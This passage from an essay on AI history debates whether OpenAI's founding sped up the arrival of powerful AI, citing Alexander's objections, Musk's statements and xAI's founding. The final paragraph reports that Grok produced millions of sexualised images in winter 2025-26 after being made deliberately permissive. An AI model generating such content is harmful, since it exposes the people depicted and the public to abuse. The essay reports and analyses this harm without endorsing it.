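Alexander objected more broadly that all three arguments justify losing time now for benefits that arrive only if many things go right later. Companies would have to become more careful just as their products became more valuable, and governments would have to react sensibly. Since then, OpenAI has stopped work at its own expense, but it has also weakened its promise to pause if its models become too dangerous. Alexander ended his post by welcoming OpenAI's new commitments and hoping it would keep them.

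Defenders of OpenAI also reply that better chips and work at other labs would have brought powerful AI at nearly the same time without it. If so, OpenAI's choices had much more effect on who built powerful AI and how they built it than on when it arrived. This is plausible for the underlying methods, since Google researchers had published the transformer. It is less plausible for the investment boom, which began when OpenAI released a chatbot to the public. Musk's statement in 2026 that creating OpenAI accelerated AI supports the critics. He was suing OpenAI at the time, but hostility alone does not explain the statement, because he was also describing an unintended result of his own decision.

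xAI enters this argument in an awkward way. A defender of OpenAI might point to the millions of sexualised images that Grok produced in the winter of 2025-26 and say that this is how AI companies behave when their founders care less about safety. But if Musk founded xAI when he did because of ChatGPT, and made Grok permissive partly to set it apart from ChatGPT, some of that harm is a consequence of OpenAI's existence. Musk is still responsible for it, because nobody at OpenAI chose how he ran his company. But to count it as a harm that OpenAI's example shows how to avoid, and not as one of the costs of having founded OpenAI, the defender would have to show that a similar company would have done similar things without it.
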